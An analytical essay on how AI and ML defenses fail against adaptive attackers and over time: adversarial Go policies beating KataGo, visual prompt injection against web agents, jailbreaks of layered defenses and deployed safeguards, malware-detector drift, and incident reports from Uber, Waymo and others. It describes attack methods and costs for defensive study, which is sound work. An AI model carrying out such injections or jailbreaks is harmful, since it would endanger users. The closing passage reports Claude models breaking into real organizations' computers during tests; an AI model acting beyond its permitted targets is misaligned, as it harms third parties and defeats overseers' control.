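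In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

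Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent against it. This opponent won in a different way, by getting KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group, but failed to do so in time. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It otherwise played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

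A year later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had started a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions showing the ring attack. KataGo stopped losing to the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents that beat it. One used a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. After the developers added positions from this and another new attack, another opponent won with a larger, oblong ring.

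For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the opponents from all the earlier rounds. To test it against an attacker from outside these rounds, they trained a separate opponent without access to the intermediate versions. That opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, won 81 percent of its games at one level of search.

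The third defense was to replace the convolutional networks that strong Go programs had used, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of its games to an opponent trained against it.

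In the table, "visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move. KataGo's December 2023 version becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
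| Nine rounds, against the last round's opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against the separate opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, against the separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The separate opponent's success depended heavily on how much KataGo searched. With eight times as many visits, KataGo beat it almost every time, although the last round's opponent still won 59 percent of games against KataGo with that many visits. More search is therefore a useful defense against some of these attacks, if the defender can spend the extra computation on every move.

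The compute shares depend on whether earlier training is counted. Training the defended KataGo took 28,296 GPU days, but 21,681 of these went into the original program. The separate opponent took 1,401 GPU days, about a fifth of the 6,615 spent on the nine rounds. The transformer's opponent took more compute in total than the transformer because it started from the original ring attack, which had taken 2,223 GPU days. Adapting that attack to the transformer took only about 400 more, compared with 563 for the transformer itself.

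The defense also made KataGo a weaker player. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds.

### Why the variants look alike to people

A person who understands the ring attack can defend against it by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent finishes surrounding the ring. This one rule works whatever the ring's size or position on the board, and whatever shape the stones inside it form. Tseng and colleagues found the variants about equally easy for people to handle, and an amateur can find the right defense virtually every time.

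These were the details that changed from one opponent to the next. KataGo learned to beat each variant it trained on, then lost to another with a differently shaped group inside the ring. It had evidently learned about particular kinds of ring but not the general rule. Similarly, the image classifiers in Zimmerli and colleagues' experiment coped with new shapes but not with new colors.

Nobody has fully explained why KataGo doesn't learn the rule. Its developer suggested that a convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer experiment is evidence against this, because the transformer had the same weakness. It lost 2.5 percent of its games even to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. Because its opponent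 evaluates positions the same way it does, the program may never explore the ones that would expose its mistake.

A developer who had put "rings" on a list of expected attacks would have covered every attack in the table except the one with the two stones. But including rings was not enough, because KataGo's training data contained many examples of them and the program still didn't generalize from them as a person would.

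Once somebody has found an attack, adding examples of it to the training data takes little computing. In the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if researchers find a way to produce them with much less computing.

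### Web agents and layered defenses

Two studies from November 2026 let attackers adapt to newer defenses for language models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker controlled a pop-up with harmless-looking text and a button that led to a malicious download or form. An adaptive attacker also had a description of the defense, saw how it responded and could try up to ten times per page, but could not see the defense's internal numbers.

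These attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Most of the defenses were already failing before the attacker adapted. Zhang and colleagues' success rates for the original pop-ups average 78 percent against screenshot-only agents and 81 percent against agents that also get the list, so adaptation added only 11 to 14 percentage points.

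The clearest effect was on SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots. Against agents with the extra list, the attack success rate rose from 15.9 to 80.6 percent. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which plain borders on the test pages had set off. Its good score on the fixed pages therefore depended on a feature that was unrelated to the attack and that an attacker could change.

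Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their original attack pages. It then stopped every attack on those pages, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 39 percent for one kind of agent and 77 percent for the other. The detector seems to have learned largely to recognize pop-ups, much as KataGo learned to recognize particular rings. The reported test used the same fixed pages, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the retrained detector would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

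The other study, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), combined several defenses. It put markers around the user's message, added a safety reminder, and had the model reread its answer in a fresh context before releasing it. It tested two small models on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacker who had ten attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the layered defense cut the success rate of fixed prompts from 34.0 to 9.7 percent, but the attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45.0 percent of requests. The defense did better on Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate rose only from 4.0 percent with fixed prompts to 11.7 percent with ten attempts.

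Most of the rise on Qwen came from the extra attempts, and the attacker learned little from the model's replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who could read the replies beat the layered defense on 48, and one who knew only that each attempt had failed beat it on 41. This difference could be due to chance. If all requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 9.7 percent per attempt would give 64 percent over ten attempts. The actual rate was lower, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

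Fixed prompts also gave a misleading comparison between simpler defenses. On Llama, the safety reminder alone and spotlighting alone looked about equally good, with attack success rates of 8.0 and 7.0 percent. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3 percent for the reminder and 31.3 percent for spotlighting. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have picked spotlighting, which failed almost twice as often under repeated attempts.

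An earlier version of the layered defense was vulnerable because it protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the protection to every request. With the final version, the models refused more harmless requests that had been worded to sound dangerous. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 9.6 percent with no defense to 19.6 percent on Qwen, and from 8.0 percent to 25.6 percent on Llama.

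Some defenses hold up against adaptive attackers in their designers' own tests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks which known harmless prompts an input resembles at each layer of the model. An attacker with full access to the model and the detector could hide almost every attack from an older detector, HiddenDetect, but the new one still caught 85 percent of adaptive attacks on one model. This result is encouraging, but the designers also devised the attack, and several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had held up in their own designers' tests.

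### Attack cost as a measure

One objection to all these experiments is that real attackers have limited time, skill and money. Nobody expects a safe to resist a burglar forever, but buyers want to know how long it would take to open. By this standard, a defense can be worthwhile even if a determined team eventually beats it. Bayoumi and colleagues say they aimed to make attacks harder rather than prevent them. Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure difficulty, and argue that a defense that falls after a day's work by a cluster of GPUs is not secure in the way a good cipher is. That is true, but needing a day on a cluster would still deter many people.

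Tseng and colleagues define a Go program's robustness at a given win rate as the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins that often, without using more computation per move than the program does. For a win rate of 50 percent, this amount can never exceed the computation used to train the program itself, since an identical program would win half the games. The computation attackers use in an experiment gives only an upper limit on the minimum, because someone else may find a method that needs less.

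The effort an attack takes, in computing time or number of tries, varies enormously across the experiments. The separate Go opponent needed 1,401 GPU days, while Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. On Gemini, the median number of tries was 13 with no defense, and none of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo raised it above 46. The Go defenses therefore look more useful when judged by the attacker's effort than by their win rates, but the defenses on Gemini look only slightly better.

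### What it takes to get past deployed safeguards

The companies with the most widely used models add their own protections, which may be stronger than the defenses in academic tests. A team at the British government's AI Security Institute tries to get past them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The team still found a way past every system it tested.

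Later figures are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's testers took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the testing team's leader, gave times for the latest models ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. Some kinds of request were also much easier to get answered than others, because companies had concentrated on protecting against particular misuses.

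*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is good evidence that safeguards can make a large difference, which calling all four models "vulnerable" would hide. But an attacker who only wants an answer can use whichever capable model costs least to break, so the strongest safeguards protect the public less than they protect the company that built them.

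Several hours of expert work is also a modest obstacle to a serious criminal. Even at $500 an hour, six hours would cost $3,000. The attacker may have to pay this only once, since a universal jailbreak works on many requests and is easy to share until the company blocks it. Some attacks can be reused more widely than others. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that pop-up pages optimized against one agent succeeded 84 to 95 percent of the time on average against two other agents with the same defenses. But in Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, only 7 percent of the jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen worked when replayed once on Llama behind the same defense.

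Prizes offer another way to estimate cost. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues paid $20,000 for 40 challenges, or $500 each, and contestants beat every one. The $500 figure understates the effort, because most of the 500 participants worked for little or nothing. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its own contest with $300,000 in prizes for getting past leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The size of a prize shows what the organizer will pay for an attack, but it is a poor guide to what the attack costs until people have tried to win it, and an unclaimed prize may mean only that the best attackers had more profitable work.

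Expert hours may not remain a stable measure of how hard a safeguard is to beat, either. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do the expert's work, a safeguard that once took six hours to beat may take much less of a person's time, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Developers would have to keep repeating these measurements with the newest attack tools as well as the newest models. The institute's December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra don't update the measurements, because the testers switched off the cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do without them (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

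## Records of how detectors decline over time

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the attacker. Dated collections of real attacks come from people who wanted to steal money or sell something. Researchers can train a detector on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. But they give up control over the experiment, because phones, software and antivirus labels changed over the same years as the attacks.

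### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008,381 Android apps from AndroZoo, an academic archive of apps from Google's store and other markets. The apps date from every year between 2013 and 2025 except 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. Haque and colleagues labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus programs. They counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and discarded apps with one to three flags. About 37 percent of the final collection is malware.

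They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks permission to send text messages. They then trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for a first test, and never retrained the models on later apps. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and scored best on the first test. AUC again measures how well the model ranks malicious apps above harmless ones.

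| | Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| False alarms on harmless apps | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| F1 score | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| AUC | 99.6% | 74.1% | 78.0% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

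In the first test, the detector had a precision of 96.7 percent and a recall of 98.3 percent, which gives an F1 score of 97.5. A low value of either lowers the score. From 2018 on, the detector caught only about 36 percent of malware, so its F1 score could not exceed 53 even with no false alarms. The other three models did no better, missing between 64 and 70 percent of malware in those years.

A model that passed anything unfamiliar would also raise few false alarms, so the low rate of false alarms is little reassurance. The AUC is more informative because it does not depend on the developer's alarm threshold. It fell by more than 20 points, so the model had become worse at telling the two kinds of app apart, and a lower threshold would not have restored its original performance.

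The averages hide large differences between years. For 2016 and 2017, the standard deviation of the miss rate is 31 percentage points. If the five repeated runs agreed closely, the model must have missed about 20 percent of malware in 2016 and about 80 percent in 2017. Its F1 score was higher between 2019 and 2022 than in 2018, then dropped sharply in 2024. The 2024 drop is hard to interpret because Haque and colleagues found only 794 malicious apps for that year and 23 for 2025, compared with more than 46,000 for 2020. Their average for 2018 to 2025 weights every year equally, so the 23 apps from 2025 count as much as all those from 2020.

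The same kind of test on an older collection, API Graph, showed a different pattern of decline. A LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 missed 22 percent of malware in 2013 and 48 percent in 2014, but its average miss rate over the next four years was 45 percent, slightly better than in 2014. A developer in 2014 could safely have predicted that an Android malware detector would get worse without updates, but could not have worked out from the training data that 2017 would be so much worse than 2016, or that the detector would partly recover two years later.

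### Tests that mix up the dates

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that the way researchers divided their data had inflated many of the published F1 scores for Android malware detectors. Those scores had reached 99, which would suggest that the problem was almost solved.

The usual method was to shuffle all the apps, train on most of them and test on the rest. But malware comes in families, groups of related programs that often share code. If a family first appeared in 2016, shuffling puts some of its variants in the training set and others in the test set. The detector then recognizes the test variants because they resemble the ones it trained on. A detector in use in 2015 would have had no examples of that family to train on.

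Testing on apps older than the training data has a similar effect, because recent training data usually includes malware from the older families too. Pendlebury and colleagues measured both effects with Drebin, a well-known detector that adds up weighted features, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and added DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 scores for tests in which 10 percent of the apps were malware.

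| Test apps | Drebin, 2014–2016 | Drebin, 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dates as the training apps, shuffled | 91 | 85 | 84 |
| Older than the training apps (for 2014–2018, both older and newer) | 76 | 64 | 62 |
| Newer than the training apps | 58 | 47 | 36 |

Only the last row resembles real use. In the shuffled test on the longer collection, the two detectors scored equally well, but in the time-ordered test Drebin was 11 points ahead. The original study, which covered a shorter period, found the opposite, with a neural network using Drebin's features averaging 64 and Drebin averaging 58. So neither the shuffled test nor a time-ordered test covering only two years of later apps could show which detector would last longer.

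Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use functions that Android added recently.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use. For Android, their sources put it between 6 and 19 percent, and they settled on 10.

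The third rule matters because precision depends on how many harmless apps a detector could falsely flag. In Kan and colleagues' time-ordered test, Drebin scored 47 when 10% of the training and test apps were malware and 80 when 90% were.

LAMDA breaks this rule on purpose. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps so that the models would train on more kinds of malware. If 10 percent of their test apps had been malware and LightGBM's average error rates had stayed the same, its F1 score would have started at about 88 and fallen to 60 and then 49, so much of the drop from 97.5 would remain. The miss rate is the better measure of the decline because it doesn't depend on the mix of test apps, though it does depend on the mix used in training. Pendlebury and colleagues found that detectors catch more malware but also raise more false alarms when malware makes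 up more of the training set. A LightGBM model trained on a realistic mix, with less malware, would therefore probably have missed even more.

LAMDA's first test also slightly breaks the rule about dates. Half of its held-out months fall at the end of 2013, before the training apps from 2014, so the starting score of 97.5 may be a little too high.

Detectors still decline on newer collections. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, trained a detector designed to cope with change on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from the next two years. Without retraining, its monthly F1 scores averaged about 61, and a conventional detector did slightly better. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite an Android detector whose F1 score fell from 99 to 76 in six months. These results are for models that nobody maintains.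 Antivirus companies update theirs, so the figures don't estimate how much malware gets past a commercial product.

### What attackers do in practice

Researchers have to examine the attacks themselves to learn how attackers got past a detector, because a falling detection rate does not show the method. A few have done so.

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied pornographic advertisements that people had altered to get past automatic filters. The researchers downloaded just over four million pictures from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo between March and August 2018. Their search tool picked out pictures that contained text or a QR code, looked for explicit content around each person, and kept the 4,353 that at least one of four existing filters had passed. In a separate check on 500 labeled pictures, 91 percent of those the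 tool flagged were in fact altered pornographic advertisements.

The alterations were crude and easy to see. About half the pictures had added noise, a third had something covering part of the body, a quarter were rotated, and a fifth were blurred. Many combined several of these. Each filter caught between 28 and 40 percent of the pictures, and 36 percent got past all four. These figures make the filters look weaker than they were, because Yuan and colleagues had thrown out every picture that all the filters caught.

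They also looked for the kind of adversarial example that researchers had studied most, in which the changes are almost invisible, and found none. To check that their tool could detect such pictures, they made 200 with a leading gradient-based method, and the tool found 196. The advertisers had evidently not used the method and didn't need to, since their customers didn't mind a visible blur.

Much of what they did resembles the attack that Goodfellow described, in which someone finds one mistake the detector makes and exploits it repeatedly. One picture appeared 4,171 times across 251 accounts. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image.

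The filters' makers could have foreseen many of these tricks. Yuan and colleagues rotated 250 ordinary explicit pictures by various angles. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference to Google's and Yahoo's filters, but rotating it by 45 degrees made it much harder for them to detect. The researchers suspected that the training pictures had not included such angles. Anyone with the filter and a few pictures could have found this weakness before release.

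The advertisers also seem to have been responding to enforcement. In a smaller check of about 80,000 pictures on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six altered advertisements, a rate roughly 14 times lower than on the Chinese sites. They attribute the difference to the Chinese sites regularly removing explicit pictures, which gave advertisers a reason to disguise them. The ratio is only approximate because the two searches differed in scale and method.

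Three years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers usually use simple tactics. The idea came from a seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which checks whether web pages are imitating a bank or an email provider. In July 2022, the detector had produced uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts.

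Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The company's detector had trouble with both unfamiliar pages and old tricks. Its developers could have tested for the old tricks, but a longer list of tricks would not have supplied examples of the unfamiliar pages.

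The 9,000 pages are ones that the detector could not classify with confidence, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely, which is what an attacker using gradients would aim for. A database of reported incidents has the same gap, because somebody has to notice an attack and work out how it was done. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this limit when they presented the paper in 2023, and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

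More recent work has not overturned their conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It explains that an intruder normally cannot obtain the detector's internal numbers or send it test queries, and may not be able to change one feature of network traffic alone because many features depend on one another. The paper also provides a citation, but no new observations of attackers.

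Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam defenses, where a message passes through several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The outcome isn't immediate. A spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer caught it, or whether a machine learning model was involved, so calculating the best attack on one model would be of limited use.

Experiments with adaptive attackers are still relevant. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the twelve defenses they tested, and most of their attacks came from trying many variants and keeping what worked. Advertisers who post a thousand versions of one picture are doing something similar. The field studies do cast doubt on how researchers measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place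 team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Measured by queries, as is usual, the winners' attack took less effort, although they may have spent far more of their own time on it. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses in machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none of those counted people's time.

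### Decline without an attacker

Models also get worse where nobody wants them to fail, and medicine has some long records of this. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which hospital patients will suffer sudden kidney damage. They trained them on 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years.

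The models still ranked patients from low to high risk about as well as before, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual probabilities, declined. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 10 percent risk go on to have the kidney injury. All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk, mainly because the injury had become less common. This is label shift, which also affects spam filters when the share of spam changes. A hospital can often correct it by lowering all the predicted risks, without any new medical knowledge.

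LightGBM's decline on Android malware was more serious, because it lost much of its ability to rank apps by risk. Comparing one hospital record with one malware record can't show that the attacker caused the whole difference, because the two differ in too many other ways. Detectors of hostile software also decline at different speeds. Kan and colleagues found less drift in collections of malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps, although their creators had just as much reason to avoid detection.

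Natural shifts are also more predictable in that classifiers that do better on the original test data usually do better on the shifted data. Rohan Taori and colleagues relied on this pattern when they judged robust models against a trend line. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs but largely kept their ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found the same pattern across many other data sets and kinds of model, with some exceptions, including a collection of tissue images from different hospitals.

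This lets a developer choose between models with some confidence, but not predict how much accuracy all of them will lose, because somebody has to collect and label examples from the new conditions before the line can be drawn. Developers also can't count on the regularity when attackers are involved. Drebin and DeepDrebin scored almost the same on shuffled apps but very differently on later ones, and adversarial attacks reduced some of the most accurate image classifiers to zero accuracy.

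### Evasion, new software and changed labels

A malware detector's performance can decline for at least three reasons. Malware authors may have altered their programs to avoid detection, the programs may have changed through ordinary software development, or the antivirus programs that supply the labels may have begun to label files differently.

Some cases are clearly evasion. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, so that analysis tools have trouble reading it. But malware authors also use ordinary programming tools, and one who rebuilds a program for a new version of Android changes many of the features that a detector relies on, without necessarily trying to fool it. Both kinds of change are recorded as missed malware. Researchers could partly separate them by updating old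 malware with only the changes that a new Android version requires and checking whether the detector still catches it.

Labels are a particular concern for 2017, the year in which LightGBM's miss rate was so high. When Haque and colleagues looked up the apps again, antivirus programs no longer flagged 5.2 percent of that year's malware at all. The number of flags had fallen by more than half for 24 percent of the malware from 2017, compared with only 0.2 percent of the malware from 2013. Some of the detector's apparent misses in 2017 may therefore have been correct.

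Doubtful labels are unlikely to explain most of the decline, however. Haque and colleagues repeated the test ten times, using only malware with a particular number of flags, from 4 to 13. LightGBM's F1 score fell steeply every time. For apps with four flags, it fell from 85 to 24 and then to 13. For apps with thirteen flags, whose labels should be much more reliable, it fell from 84 to 21 and then rose slightly to 23.

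Labeling also makes it hard to say how fast new types of malware appear. The collection contains 1,380 named families, plus 150,604 malicious apps listed as "singletons", or 41 percent of all the malware. If each singleton were its own type, the Good–Turing estimate would put the chance that the next malicious app is of a new type at about 41 percent. But Haque and colleagues also describe the singletons as apps for which their labeling tool found no family name, so many of them may belong to families that already have names. Singletons rose from 3 percent of the malware in 2013 to 66 percent in 2020, which could mean that attackers became far more inventive or that antivirus companies' labels became less specific.

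The most successful evasions are not counted as misses in these records. If every antivirus program misses a malicious app, the researchers label it harmless, and a detector that also passes it is scored as correct. If one to three programs flag the app, the researchers leave it out. Pendlebury and colleagues put such borderline apps at about 13 percent of the archive. The true miss rates are therefore probably higher than the measured ones, but nobody can calculate how much higher from the same labels.

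## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

Miss rates like those for Android malware measure how often a system fails, but they don't show what its developers knew before each failure. Investigators of a single incident can often find this out by interviewing staff and reading internal documents. Their reports therefore help show whether a failure that nobody had listed could have been listed in advance.

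People who know how an incident ended find it harder to judge the incident fairly. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had read the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

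A fairer test of foreseeability uses only evidence from before the incident, such as a warning, a training exercise or an earlier accident. The evidence also has to be specific enough for a developer to know what to test. If "users may misbehave" counted as a warning, almost any failure would count as foreseeable.

The five incidents below involve an Uber test car, Waymo's robotaxis, Anthropic's Claude models, and Microsoft's Tay and Copilot. Only Tay and Copilot failed because someone was trying to make them fail.

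### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

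The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would continue along that lane, and treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it kept labeling the person as a pedestrian.

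The software never labeled the woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, and the software labeled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

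Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 miles per hour and was roughly 22 meters from the pedestrian. Stopping at the hardest braking the software allowed would have taken at least 27 meters. The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

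The software depended on people crossing at crosswalks, or at least on its label for them staying the same. The woman broke that assumption by crossing outside a crosswalk, which pedestrians do every day. Arizona's traffic law even has a rule for such crossings. Uber already knew about the hazard but had not designed the software to handle it. The company had trained its operators on a closed course, with motorized dummies, to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people while the software was driving.

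The operator was supposed to be the backup, but was streaming a television show on a phone. The board named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and, in autumn 2017, cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking. It also changed the software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This shows the changes worked for this crash, but it is weak evidence about other crashes because the engineers already knew what the software would face.

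### Closed freeway lanes

Months before California suspended its freeway service, Waymo had a written record of its cars driving into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

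According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to return on June 25.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11. The department's stated reason was that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite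 corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

In November, the ordinary work of road crews and police broke the assumption that the summer's repair had taught the cars to stay out of closed lanes. Waymo had identified construction zones as a hazard about seven months earlier, so adding them to a list would not have helped. If the November closure looked different from those in spring, the repair was too narrow, much as KataGo learned to handle some rings of stones but not others. If it looked the same, the repair didn't work. The summer update also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so that improvement may not have helped on Interstate 280.

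Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It must show California that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the state's freeways. Waymo later filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still developing the remedy for the closed-lane recall.

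Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, and Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Cars with a good average record can still fail repeatedly in one unusual setting. A list of incidents shows what went wrong in that setting, but not whether the cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet.

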